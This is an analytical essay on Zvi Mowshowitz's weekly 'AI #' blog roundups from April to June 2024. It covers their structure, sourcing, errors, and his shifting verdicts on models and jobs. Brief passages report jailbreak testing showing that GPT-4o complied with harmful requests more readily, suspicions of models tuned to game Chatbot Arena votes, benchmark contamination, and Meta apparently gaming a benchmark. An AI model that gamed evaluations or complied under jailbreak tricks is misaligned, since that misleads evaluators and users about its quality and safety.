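# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly "AI #" posts, April to June 2024: structure, sources and recurring themes

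## What the weekly posts were and how each issue was laid out

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and signs his posts as Zvi. He used to play the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and later worked as a trader. In *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said he had been thinking about AI in one way or another for decades. When the podcast's producers introduced his eleventh appearance, *Pick Your Poison* (2026), they credited him with five or more long posts a week and called him the closest thing the field has to a "running chronicle".

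The main part of that output is a numbered weekly roundup. Each title consists of "AI #", a number, and a short phrase that is usually a pun. Zvi started the numbering in February 2023 with *AI #1: Sydney and Bing*, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, was alarming its first users. He has continued the series since, and AI #195 appeared in November 2026. That matches a weekly schedule, since one issue a week after #70 would put #195 on November 19, 2026.

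Zvi publishes on Substack, keeps a second copy on WordPress, and cross-posts to LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI long before ChatGPT existed. He writes for people who already follow the field and rarely explains who a company or an X user is. In *AI #58* he quoted the developer Sully Omarr, who found that highly paid tech workers he knew had heard of ChatGPT but knew nothing else about the available models. Zvi was dismayed that anyone in the industry knew so little, though he thought it excusable in people outside it.

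### The thirteen issues of April to June 2024

Every issue opens with a few paragraphs in which Zvi picks out the week's main event, sometimes without much enthusiasm. In *AI #63*, he expected people to remember the week for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures and interactions of biological molecules, but admitted that he and everyone else had gone straight back to thinking about other things. He was more excited a week later in *AI #64*, declaring that the race was on after OpenAI and Google had both shown assistants that could see, listen and talk.

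Other introductions are as much about Zvi as about the news. In *AI #68*, Zvi (2024) led with Apple Intelligence, Apple's plan to build AI into all its devices, and then lamented that he had been summoned for jury duty. He opened *AI #69* by scolding Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, for founding yet another company to build superintelligence. The oddest introduction is in *AI #65* (Zvi, 2024), from late May, which followed what he called the busiest two weeks so far and mostly listed eight subjects he would *not* be covering. By the end of June he had worked through most of that backlog, and he boasted of it in *AI #70*. The one big story that week was Anthropic's new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

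In *AI #61*, Zvi (2024) wrote ruefully that the release of Meta's Llama 3 "was supposed to be" the week's big news, but investors had reacted badly to the company's earnings.

| Issue | Title | Substack date (2024) | Lead item in the introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| #58 | Stargate AGI | April 4 | No single lead; image editing in DALL-E 3 is the new product he picks out |
| #59 | Model Updates | April 11 | Upgrades to Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 |
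| #60 | Oh the Humanity | April 18 | Poor reviews of the Humane AI pin, a wearable assistant |
| #61 | Meta Trouble | April 25 | Meta releases Llama 3 |
| #62 | Too Soon to Tell | May 2 | An unexplained model called "gpt2-chatbot" |
| #63 | Introducing Alpha Fold 3 | May 9 | AlphaFold 3 |
| #64 | Feel the Mundane Utility | May 16 | GPT-4o and Google's rival assistant |
| #65 | I Spy With My AI | May 23 | Eight postponed subjects |
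| #66 | Oh to Be Less Online | May 30 | His trip to LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley |
| #67 | Brief Strange Trip | June 6 | His return from LessOnline, behind on his writing |
| #68 | Remarkably Reasonable Reactions | June 13 | Apple Intelligence |
| #69 | Nice | June 20 | Sutskever founds Safe Superintelligence |
| #70 | A Beautiful Sonnet | June 27 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an otherwise quiet week |

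An issue's title often refers to something other than its lead item. "I Spy With My AI", for example, refers to Recall, a Microsoft feature that records everything a user does on a computer, but Recall does not appear in that issue's introduction.

Zvi posts on Thursdays. The WordPress address of #61 contains the date April 25, 2024, and the quarter's other issues appeared at seven-day intervals before and after it. Copies on other sites can have later dates. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns LessWrong posts into synthetic speech, lists #68 under June 14, the day after it appeared on Substack. Issue #61 reached LessWrong about a week late because the site's automatic import failed, and it came with an apology from habryka, one of the people who run the site. A reader had already noticed it was missing and linked to the WordPress original in the comments on *AI #62*.

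### The contents list and the recurring sections

After the introduction comes a contents list, and Zvi attaches a remark to every entry. Some remarks are summaries, as in #65, where he notes that the state senate had passed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Others are verdicts, such as the one in #58 that the economist Larry Summers and his colleagues "continue to have faith in nothing happening". Many are only jokes. Someone who reads only the list will learn the week's main events and get a fair idea of what Zvi thought of them.

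The issues are very long. #65 runs to about 74,000 characters and #70 to about 78,000, or roughly 12,000 to 13,000 words each. #63 is shorter, at 48,000 characters, while #69 reaches nearly 87,000. Under #59, one reader posted a thirteen-bullet summary of the post written by Claude Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model.

The body of an issue moves roughly from practical use, through news and policy, to arguments about human extinction, and closes with humor. This structure was stable across #58, #65 and #70, which have 21, 22 and 21 sections, excluding the introduction and contents list. Twelve sections appear in all three issues, in the same order.

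The first two sections are "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". Mundane utility is Zvi's name for the practical value of present AI systems, as distinct from transformative effects or catastrophe. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt worried that AI servants would make life too easy for children, Zvi set transformative AI aside as "another story" and said he was very much an optimist about mundane AI. He considered the chatbots of 2024 to be already the greatest educational tool in history.

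The opening section collects uses of AI that worked. In #65, a homeowner fighting a housing association had requested its records, and the association dumped all of them at once. The homeowner spent $9 using OpenAI's models to turn the records into a map, which showed that the association enforced its rules selectively. In the same section, the policy writer Matt Bruenig used Google's Gemini Flash to extract the data from 66,000 labor-board cases and had ChatGPT write the script that made them browsable.

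The companion section is for failures, though Zvi uses the heading loosely. In #58 it covered Amazon's checkout-free grocery stores, where, according to a post he quoted, more than 1,000 workers in India had been monitoring the shoppers. It also included his long reply to the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, who thought it odd that chatbots refuse to produce pornography when any search engine will find it. In #70 the lead example was Apple's decision to delay its AI features in the European Union. Apple blamed the bloc's Digital Markets Act, and the technology itself had not failed.

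"Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" covers fakes, scams, spam and artificial companions. A typical entry, in #58, is about OpenAI's Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. Zvi told readers to stop reading and turn off voice identification at any service that used it to verify them. In #63 he followed the section with a one-off, "Automation Illustrated", about a company accused of supplying newspapers and magazines with AI-written product reviews. There he adopted "slop" as his word for unwanted AI-generated content, giving up "drek", which he had favored. "They Took Our Jobs", which follows, is about employment.

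Three short sections of announcements and news come next. "Get Involved" lists job openings, grants, courses and conferences, mostly in AI safety, such as a meeting in Tokyo in #58 and hiring and fast grants at the UK's AI Safety Institute in #65. "Introducing" lists new products and models, and "In Other AI News" covers the remaining company news, from licensing deals to resignations. In "Quiet Speculations", Zvi responds to other people's forecasts and questions about where AI is going, such as what it would do to interest rates, whether an AI could be a legal person, and how long current trends will hold.

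"The Quest for Sane Regulations" covers laws, bills and lobbying, and "The Week in Audio" covers podcasts and talks, including his own. "Rhetorical Innovation" covers how people argue over AI risk, such as new analogies, good short statements of a position, and recurring bad arguments. In the contents list of #58, he wrote of it, "The search for better critics continues." "The Lighter Side", made up of jokes and memes, is always last.

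The contents lists of #63, #64, #68 and #69 also follow this pattern, with a few exceptions. Nine of the twelve sections appear in all seven lists. #64 has neither "Get Involved" nor "Introducing", and it puts the audio section before regulation. #69 has no "They Took Our Jobs". Zvi used this layout before these issues and kept using it afterwards. In *AI #27*, from 2023, he complained about publishers who ran AI-written articles without proper human editing. By *AI #121 Part 1* he was splitting a week's issue into multiple posts, but the mundane-utility sections had kept their place. The contents list of *AI #155*, from 2026, still begins with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility".

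### What changed from week to week

Around the fixed sections Zvi kept a second group that he brought out when he had material for them. This is how often the main ones turn up in the seven contents lists:

| Section | Issues, of #58, #63, #64, #65, #68, #69 and #70 |
|---|---|
| Fun With Image Generation | #58, #63, #68, #69, #70 |
| Copyright Confrontation | #65, #68, #69, #70 |
| The Art of the Jailbreak (getting round a model's safeguards) | #58, #68, #69, #70 |
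| Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult | #58, #64, #68, #69 |
| People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone | #58, #64, #68, #69, #70 |
| Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone | #68, #69, #70 |

The number of sections varied much more than the comparison of #58, #65 and #70 suggests. #63 has 17 and #68 has 29. Much of the difference comes from sections that Zvi created for a single story, whose titles usually contain puns. "Stargate AGI" in #58 covered plans for a giant data center, and he thought the name suited a cautionary tale. "Reddit and Weep" in #65 covered Reddit's deal with OpenAI, which had drawn surprisingly little reaction from the site's users. "Bumbling and Mumbling" in #64 covered a proposal by the founder of the dating app Bumble that people's AI "concierges" should date one another first.

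He tends to put a one-off section near the regular section that would otherwise have held the story. "Reddit and Weep" comes immediately before "In Other AI News", and "Stargate AGI" immediately after it. "You've Got Seoul" in #70, on the intergovernmental AI summit held in South Korea in May, comes just before the material on regulation. He had put off the summit and seven other subjects in #65, commenting that the summit had been remarkably quiet, and returned to it five weeks later.

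Zvi also reused some sections he had created for a single story. He introduced "I Spy With My AI" in #65 to cover Microsoft's Recall, and used it again in #68 when Microsoft changed the feature to make it, in his words, "slightly less crazy". SB 1047 had its own section in #65 and #70, and two in #68, one for the more reasonable reactions to the bill and one for the less reasonable ones.

The section "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" is often brief. It collects statements from people who take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. Zvi is one of those people, and the section is partly a record of who else has said so in public. In #64 the entry was Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large following on X, whom Zvi summed up as "excited but terrified". In #69 the people featured were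 worried, "but not maximally worried".

The heading appears in the contents lists of #58 and #70 but not #65, though #65 still covered the subject. Zvi devoted a long section of it to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company's commitment to pause training or deployment if a model shows specified dangerous capabilities before adequate safeguards are ready. He devoted another to a Politico article that he thought framed the debate as though safety did not matter. He also said in that issue that he was cutting material to get the post out. #63, the shortest issue measured, does not have the heading either.

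Its counterpart, "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone", covers people who think the danger is small, distant or imaginary. Zvi presents their arguments in order to answer them, and his attitude shows in his remarks in the contents lists, such as "Why not?" in #68 and "What even is ASI?" (artificial superintelligence) in #70. Issues #58 and #64 include only the section for people who are worried. From #68 to the end of the quarter, the two sections appeared together, directly before the jokes, and Zvi was still pairing them in early 2025, in *AI #101*.

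## How he gathered, quoted and sorted the material

Zvi found most of his material on X, which he still called Twitter in 2024. He had explained how he used the site in *How to Best Use Twitter* (2022), a post from the early weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when he was following the war and the pandemic. He knew of no other practical way to keep up with events in real time. He thought newspapers and television were too slow and, apart from Bloomberg's coverage of markets, mostly showed him how people wanted to sell a story.

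Much of the post is practical advice. Zvi avoided Twitter's default feed because its algorithm hid posts he wanted and showed him others twice, and he could never tell when he had finished. He used TweetDeck, a free program that displays several feeds in columns, and sorted accounts by subject into lists of roughly 20 to 100 people. Before following anyone, he looked through their posts to judge the average quality, and he warned that more than about 300 people was probably too many to follow. He would mute or block someone over a single obnoxious post. He made an exception for his politics list, because he wanted to know what people he found wrong and irritating were saying.

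Zvi knew that a feed like this depends heavily on who is in it. Almost everyone he could find posting about the war wanted Ukraine to win, and he thought it nearly impossible to assemble a feed without that bias. He therefore looked for people who were visibly trying to work out what was true, since he saw little reason for anyone to fake that. This helps in judging the people in a feed, but not in noticing who is missing.

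In February 2024 he described his working day in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He had no fixed schedule and chose what to work on based on the news, his backlog and what interested him that day. He averaged six or seven hours a day on AI, mostly between 8:00 and 6:00, and took Saturdays off when he could. He warned that people mistake Twitter for real life, and thought that most of the people there who were hostile to AI safety mattered little outside it.

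Zvi told 80,000 Hours that AI tools would probably help him much less than they would help an ordinary office worker, because his work was so unusual. In 2026, Cognitive Revolution reported that he now found AI editing good enough to use.

### From a post to an entry

Besides X, #65 draws on news articles, podcasts, company announcements, an open letter from a state senator, and private information. Zvi had heard from an unnamed source that OpenAI was telling its employees it would change its exit documents, and that it had never confiscated anyone's vested equity for refusing to sign. He also printed contact details for Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, so that former employees with something to report could reach her.

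He tried to gather evidence himself by asking people to "like" a post on X if they were not bound by a non-disparagement agreement with an AI company or by a secrecy agreement that stopped them from disclosing one. After 168 likes, he had found one employee of Google DeepMind and one of Anthropic. The result is weak evidence of how common such agreements were, because people who did not respond might have signed one or never seen the post.

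Zvi's own trials of AI products are just as informal. In #65, after people complained about the AI answers at the top of Google's search results, he ran some searches and found that simple queries now produced ordinary results, while complicated questions brought up an AI answer. By #66, a week later, screenshots of ridiculous answers were circulating widely, including advice to put glue on pizza. He had GPT-4o invent absurd questions so that he could measure how often Google got them wrong, but none triggered an AI answer, so he reported that he had no data.

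In each entry, Zvi gives the speaker's name, a colon and the text of the post, then puts any replies underneath in the same format. His own response comes last, without a label. In #65, for example, the writer Aella describes giving ChatGPT the transcript of a teenage breakup and asking which person was more emotionally mature. ChatGPT picked Aella. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replies that people will change how they talk to impress language models, or will learn to phrase prompts so that ChatGPT takes their side. Zvi responds, "Why not both?" and predicts that both will happen.

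Square brackets usually mark his insertions. Some explain an abbreviation or supply a surname. In one he notes that he has turned part of the senator's letter into a numbered list, and in another he cuts off an argument between two X users because the rest "gets less interesting". An ellipsis on its own line marks a cut. He quotes so many people in an issue that a LessWrong reader who made AI-narrated versions gave each of them a separate voice.

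Many entries are much shorter, just a link and a sentence or two. In *AI #60* (2024), Zvi reported in one sentence that Sebastian Borgeaud had admitted to a bug in the code behind the Chinchilla paper, an influential study of how to scale language models. He linked directly to Borgeaud's post. He often begins with "Claim that" when he has not checked something, as he did in #65 with a tip that GPT-4o handles documents better in LaTeX, a typesetting format.

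### An example: Microsoft's Recall

Recall, which Microsoft announced in the same week as #65, saves snapshots of the screen that the user can search in ordinary language. Zvi built the first half of his section on it almost entirely from quotations, attributed to eight names. Two of the names refer to the same source, since Windows Latest, a site that covers Microsoft's software, appears under its own name and under that of one of its writers. The other six are Elon Musk, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, and three lesser-known commenters, Seth Burn, "Aaron" and TorNis Entertainment.

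Zvi follows Windows Latest's announcement with jokes and outrage. Burn remarks that Recall might have broken some laws, if there were laws about such things. Aaron predicts that every government agency will ban it, and Musk compares it to an episode of the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. Buterin then asks whether the recordings stay on the computer or go to a central server, which he thinks would cross a line. Zvi adds in brackets, "Satya says it is all being done locally," referring to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. This corrects the impression that Microsoft might be collecting everyone's screens, though Zvi had only the company's word for it.

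Mowshowitz next quotes a long passage from Windows Latest on uses for Recall, such as finding an old conversation with a colleague or a file in a crowded downloads folder. TorNis calls it a keylogger and screen recorder "with extra steps". Another bracket contains a mock statement in which Microsoft promises to take security seriously and then announces that Windows will record everyone's passwords. In the last and most damaging quotation, Beaumont cites Microsoft's own FAQ to show that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers.

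Only then does Zvi take over. He had hoped that users would have to turn Recall on themselves, but Beaumont had found a Microsoft page indicating that it would be on by default. Beaumont also showed that an attacker could switch it on silently, and Zvi would not trust a Windows update not to do the same. He gave users three options:

1. Use Recall, and accept that anyone who gets into the computer, whether a crook, the FBI or a spouse, can see everything they have done on it.
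2. Treat the computer as already compromised, never enter a password on it, and do anything sensitive on another device.
3. Turn Recall off and make certain that the machine cannot use it.

Zvi declined to say which option was best. If the feature proved useful, he expected many people to take the first option and almost nobody the second, except perhaps on gaming PCs. He wrote that people had always given up privacy for a little convenience and that yelling at them did not help. He also saw the attraction of an assistant that remembers everything. He predicted that phones would do a version of this by default within a few years, and opened a prediction market, where people could bet on how soon it would happen and the prices served as probability estimates.

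At the very end, Zvi cited the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had called Microsoft's launch one of the most compelling events he had attended in a long time. Zvi pointed out that Thompson had not mentioned privacy or security.

This method can be fast. Within days of the announcement, readers had the two most important facts, Recall's default setting and its failure to hide passwords, and could trace both to Microsoft. But the selection of quotations is lopsided. None of the eight people quoted at length defends Recall, and the one enthusiast gets two short quotations and an immediate rebuttal. Nobody checks Aaron's prediction about government agencies. Zvi's own discussion is more balanced than the quotations because he takes Recall's benefits seriously.

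### The backlog

Zvi writes separate posts on subjects too large for the weekly issue. In #64, he put off three subjects that needed proper attention: the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI, a report on AI from a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, and a podcast interview with OpenAI's John Schulman. A week later he had published posts on the resignations and the podcast, as well as one on OpenAI's dispute with Scarlett Johansson and one on the new products from OpenAI and Google.

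They did not clear the backlog. He described #65 as the "middle third" of his material, the topics he could cover there and still thought worth including. He guessed that at least six of the eight postponed subjects, all but the Seoul summit and the miscellaneous papers, would get their own posts.

| Subject postponed in #65 (May 23) | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Schumer's AI report | Companion post, on LessWrong by May 25 |
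| Tyler Cowen's claim that the AI safety movement had died | Zvi wrote a full post, shelved it, and ran a summary in #66 |
| The Seoul summit | Section in #70 (June 27) |
| Anthropic's interpretability paper | Companion post before #66 (May 30) |
| DeepMind's scaling policy | #66 promised a post for the next day |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for how models should behave | Companion post on June 21 |
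| The continuing trouble at OpenAI | Companion post before #66, then back in the queue |
| Miscellaneous papers and reports | Zvi named none, so nobody can trace them individually |

His guess was a little high, since only five of the six got a post, even counting the promised one on DeepMind. The sixth was to be his answer to Cowen, an economist and blogger, whose claim he had already called badly timed. Zvi finished that post but decided not to publish it. He gave no reason, although elsewhere in #66 he wrote that answering X's response to Y's response to Z rarely convinces anyone except X, Y and Z.

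The queue also grew while he worked on it. He put OpenAI back in it after Helen Toner, a former board member, gave an interview about the company. The topics he cleared in #70 included a RAND report on the theft of AI models, which he had not named in May. He still had the problem a year later, when he promised in *AI #121 Part 1* to raise the bar for inclusion "once again".

Delay helped by giving him time to read. Zvi's rule for legislation is "RTFB", or "read the bill" with an expletive added. He applied it at the start of *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* (2024), although the report was not strictly a bill, and insisted that there is no substitute. He had found other people's summaries unreliable even when he shared their politics. In #65, he wrote that when he looked into bills that critics described as catastrophic, they nearly always turned out to be terrible, but less terrible than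 claimed. He regretted that he knew of nobody who did this kind of reading on other topics.

### Mistakes and loaded labels

He could not read everything so closely, and some entries were wrong. In #66 he repeated a story that the toy company Hasbro wanted AI voices for a *My Little Pony* series and that the producer had shut the show down in protest. The source was someone impersonating a Hasbro employee. Zvi added a note that the story was untrue and left the original text in place. In #58 he included an article about ordering kiosks at McDonald's, and a LessWrong commenter pointed out that it dated from 2018.

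Other entries are hard to check. #66 quotes a warning about Google from an account that had since gone private, so the links no longer worked. In #65 Zvi relayed one commentator's description of what the advocacy group GLAAD wanted from technology companies, so it reached his readers third-hand.

Astral Codex Ten's *Links for May 2024* (2024), another roundup from the same period, warns readers of this risk at the start, saying that its author has not independently verified each link and that commenters usually find two or three that are wrong or misleading. Zvi's #65 has no such general warning, though he often flags individual items, for instance by admitting that he has not read a paper.

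He could also check a claim carefully and then guess at the motive behind it. In #65 he covered a claim by an X user named Jimmy Apples that Meta would not release its largest Llama 3 model. Apples gave no evidence, and blamed California's AI bill and a major donor to AI safety causes. Zvi looked for an independent source and found none. He noted that Meta's Yann LeCun had said the model was still being tuned, and that a prediction market put the chance of release at 86%. That was good reason to doubt the rumor, and Meta did release the model in July. But Zvi also assumed, without evidence, that the rumor was a "disingenuous inception attempt", meaning an effort to plant an idea by asserting it. He used the word "inception" for Cowen's claim too, and for an article in Politico.

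The Politico article, by Matthew Kaminski, described the politics of AI as a contest between "Big Tech" and "Silicon Valley", with both wary of Washington. Zvi counted words in the article and found that "safety" and "risk" each appeared twice, never in connection with danger from AI, and that "existential" and "catastrophic" did not appear at all. He quoted the relevant sentences so readers could judge for themselves. He also gave Kaminski credit for treating advocates of open models as businesses with their own interests, and for no longer casting people worried about safety as the villains.

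His evidence supports the complaint that the article ignored the safety arguments for regulating AI, but not his conclusion that Politico was "extraordinarily disingenuous and hostilely motivated" and that this was "de facto enemy action". A reporter who thinks lobbying is mainly about money could have written the same article in good faith. Zvi considered a kinder reading, in which Kaminski was warning that the whole industry dismissed safety for the sake of profit, but doubted Politico was capable of such subtlety.

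One LessWrong reader was confused, having always assumed that "Big Tech" and "Silicon Valley" were the same thing. A reply, apparently from Zvi, explained that "Big Tech" meant large established companies and "Silicon Valley" meant startups. The reader objected that Intel and Nvidia have their headquarters in the middle of Silicon Valley, and advised against writing for a tiny audience that shares all of the author's cultural references.

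## How his verdicts on AI models and jobs changed over the quarter

Zvi's favorite model changed three times between April and June 2024, while his opinion about jobs barely changed. He began with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o when it came out in May, gradually returned to Opus within two weeks, and ended the quarter with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### From Claude Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

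If he could keep only one subscription, Zvi wrote in *AI #58*, it would be Claude, followed by Google's Gemini Advanced and then GPT-4. He thought most people should use several models, though, and gave his own rule for choosing:

- Gemini Advanced for basic facts and explanations
- Claude for code, creative work and anything that needs intelligence or nuance
- Gemini Pro 1.5, which could take in very long documents, for a big paper
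- ChatGPT for a particular feature, such as its ability to run code
- Perplexity, an AI search engine, for recent events
- a different model, if the first one fails

OpenAI updated GPT-4 Turbo five days later and called it "majorly improved". The programmer Simon Willison complained in *Three major LLM releases in 24 hours (plus weeknotes)* that nobody knew what that meant. By #60 Zvi had results from the research group Epoch AI, which had tested the new version on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It had improved substantially but still scored below Claude Opus, though GPQA is small and the margins of error overlapped. Zvi called the update a solid improvement within the same generation.

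Two other products did badly that week. The reviewer Marques Brownlee called the Humane pin the worst product he had ever reviewed, and Zvi agreed that nobody should buy it, although he thought a later device of this kind might be very useful. The makers of Devin, an AI software engineer, had shown it completing a job from the freelancing site Upwork. A YouTube programmer reviewed the footage and found that Devin had not delivered what the client asked for and had spent much of its time fixing bugs in its own code. Zvi still thought Devin had some value, mainly because generally credible people had tried and liked it, though he admitted they might not be objective.

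He had been easier to impress two weeks earlier. In *AI #58* an X user who had visited a startup described watching its system build a working app in 20 minutes from a written description. Zvi called this "a much better demo than an actual demo", because the visitor had chosen the task and the founder could hardly have rehearsed it. The point is sensible, but he had only the visitor's account.

Zvi reported in #61 that everyone was impressed by Llama 3, but that Meta's shares had fallen 15% after the company announced strong revenue and heavy spending on AI. The fall is weak evidence of the model's quality. Fortune's *You can't blame investors for being skeptical of Meta's enormous AI outlay* (2024) pointed to Meta's record with the metaverse, where its Reality Labs division had lost over $16 billion the previous year, and to the fact that Meta gives its Llama models away.

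In #62, Zvi discussed "gpt2-chatbot", a strong model that had appeared without explanation on a public testing site and then vanished. Its output identified it as an OpenAI model, but Zvi gave this little weight because Claude Opus often misidentified itself the same way because of its training data. He declined to guess who had made it. Within a week, an error message exposed details of OpenAI's systems and confirmed that the model was OpenAI's, as Willison (2024) reported in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*. The model was an early version of GPT-4o.

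GPT-4o cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo and was extremely fast, and in #64 Zvi made ChatGPT his default again. A week later, after using it more, he liked it less. By #66 he was using Opus again whenever quality mattered and he could wait, GPT-4o for questions where it was "smart enough", and Gemini for a few niche jobs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended the back-and-forth over which model was best. It was about twice as fast as Opus, cheaper, and better at most things. In #70 Zvi considered it clearly best for most purposes. He reported that one user still preferred GPT-4o for math, and that another thought Anthropic's models were pretentious and poor at following instructions. Zvi answered that if most people got much better results after switching to Sonnet, he was inclined to believe them.

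### How he judged a model

That answer is typical of Zvi's method, which relied on reports from users he followed, his own daily use, and Chatbot Arena, the site where gpt2-chatbot had appeared. Visitors to the Arena type a question, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models, much as chess players are ranked.

He mostly ignored benchmarks, the standard tests that companies quote when they release a model. In #62 he gave a reason, which is that test questions can leak into the text on which companies train their models, so a model might score well by remembering answers. This can happen with GSM8k, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, because its questions are public. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this by commissioning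 GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by humans in the same style and at the same difficulty. A model should score about the same on both sets unless it has memorized answers from GSM8k.

Some families of models did worse, including Mistral's and Microsoft's Phi, but the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little sign of it. Zvi concluded that GSM8k had a "huge data contamination problem" and that other benchmarks probably did too. That conclusion is too sweeping for the models he used, but he had already made a partial exception for those three companies, and he gave Meta credit for doing better on the test than he expected.

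A company can train a model to please the people who vote in the Arena, even though there are no fixed questions to memorize. In #65 Zvi suspected OpenAI of doing this with GPT-4o. He found the model "not so great aside from its speed" for text, and several developers told him it made more silly mistakes than GPT-4 Turbo, especially by matching prompts to familiar patterns. He also suggested that a model could win votes by answering when its rivals refuse. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had tried 50 harmful requests with a few common tricks and found that GPT-4o complied more readily than OpenAI's earlier models.

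None of this shows what OpenAI was aiming at, and some contrary evidence soon appeared. In the week of #66, Scale AI, where Zhang and colleagues worked, launched its own rankings, using private questions that no company could have trained on. GPT-4o also ranked first there, with Claude Opus and two others close behind. Zvi welcomed the rankings, though he worried about Scale's conflicts of interest.

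Later events made the general worry look reasonable. In 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in the Arena, and Platformer's *Meta's Llama drama* described the company as "seemingly caught gaming a key benchmark". The same spring OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. In a statement Willison quoted, the company admitted that the update had done well in trials with users, although some expert testers had thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

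The measures Zvi used to judge models gave different results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He expected it to take first place in the Arena, probably by a decent margin, but it came first for coding and second overall, behind GPT-4o. That fits his suspicion about GPT-4o, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that Zvi and the developers he followed cared about code and difficult questions, while the average Arena visitor wanted something else.

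### Jobs and economic growth

Zvi was optimistic about jobs in the short term. In #60 he agreed with Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, that a department of 15 people who become 50% more productive will rarely shrink to 10, because most companies have more useful work than they can afford to do. And if AI makes people richer, they will want more services, which somebody has to provide.

His optimism depended on the AI being unable to provide them too. In #66 he discussed the cash machine, a favorite example of economists, which supposedly led to more bank tellers by making branches cheaper to run. The number of tellers did rise between 1980 and 2010, but more slowly than the US population, which grew from about 223 million to 310 million. Zvi concluded that automation often expands an industry at first, and then becomes good enough to reduce the number of people working in it. Those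 people have always found work elsewhere, but he thought a sufficiently capable AI would take that work as well.

He made the same argument in #70 against the economist Michael Strain, who had written a long case for optimism. Strain argued that when a machine takes over one task, people move on to another. Zvi agreed for the near future, but warned that machines might eventually do the new task too, and whatever came after it. He thought Strain had shown only that tools don't cause lasting unemployment, and had assumed that AI would always be a tool.

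In the same issue he cited a survey of Texas firms. Nearly 40% used AI. Of those, 10% said it had reduced their need for workers, 2% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. The survey counted a firm that needed one fewer clerk the same as one that closed a department. Zvi's summary that there were "no signs of changes to employment" was more reassuring than these results, since reductions outnumbered increases by five to one. He had been more careful in *AI #58*, where he noted that firms using AI were adding staff but might be taking business, and therefore jobs, from competitors.

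Avital Balwit, who worked at Anthropic, was much less optimistic than Strain. She expected AI to automate most knowledge work within a few years, but to take much longer to automate physical work such as childcare. In #65 Zvi called that world highly implausible and opened a prediction market on whether Balwit would be working in 2030. He argued that if AI could do all knowledge work, it could work out how to automate plumbing, and if it couldn't, enough tasks would remain for people who wanted a job. But even if AI could design a robot plumber, building millions of them would take factories, materials and time, so Balwit's world could exist for years before the robots were built.

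The argument about growth was more heated. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had joined OpenAI's board, thought AI might eventually replace almost all forms of labor but expected no "productivity miracle" soon. He cited the "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend time and money reorganizing around a new technology and see the gains years later. In *AI #58* Zvi agreed that if models never got beyond the level he expected of GPT-5, the largest economic effects might well come 5 to 20 years later. But he objected to applying the same reasoning to an AI that could do nearly every job, including the physical ones.

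He also expected a smaller productivity miracle quite soon. His threshold came from Claude, which suggested productivity growth of 4% to 5% a year against a baseline of 3%. That baseline is too high. A few paragraphs later, Zvi gave the average for 1990 to 2020 as 2.0%.

Zvi was harsher on Goldman Sachs. The policy writer James Pethokoukis had summarized the bank's research as predicting that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth for a decade, and 0.4 points to GDP growth. Zvi calculated that after ten years people would be 16% more productive, but the economy would produce only 4% more. Output equals productivity multiplied by hours worked, so both figures can hold over the same decade only if people work about 10% fewer hours, yet Goldman saw hardly any layoffs due to AI. The figures may describe different decades, though. In #65, Zvi reported the 1.5-point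 estimate as applying to the ten years *after* widespread adoption, and a forecast for the years before that would naturally be lower.

The economists had a better case than Zvi allowed. According to Pethokoukis's summary, fewer than 5% of firms formally used generative AI, held back by privacy concerns and lack of knowledge. Early adopters reported a median productivity gain of 16%, but a gain of that size in a few firms adds little to national output. Zvi suspected that many more employees were using AI informally, and he was probably right, though informal use doesn't change how a company is organized. In #64 he quoted an estimate by Daron Acemoglu of MIT that AI would profitably replace or augment only about 5% of tasks over the next decade. Zvi replied only that he was "out" if people wouldn't take the question seriously, and he never said which tasks Acemoglu had missed.

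Economists can also answer his claim about the long run with the principle of comparative advantage. It can be efficient to leave some work to people even when AI is better at all of it, as long as computing power is scarce and has more valuable uses. This would keep people in work, but the principle doesn't guarantee that they would earn enough to live on. The dispute therefore depends on how capable and how cheap AI becomes, which employment figures from 2024 couldn't settle.

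### What became of the forecasts

Zvi's clearest prediction of his own in these issues was in #70, where he expected OpenAI to "retake the visible lead with GPT-5". In April, in the companion post *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, he had agreed that GPT-5 would be key evidence on whether progress was stalling, and warned against reading much into a delay before 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it went to the top of the Arena's text ranking. Zvi was right by that measure, but the leading model had changed several times in the 14 months since his prediction, and Anthropic had long since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

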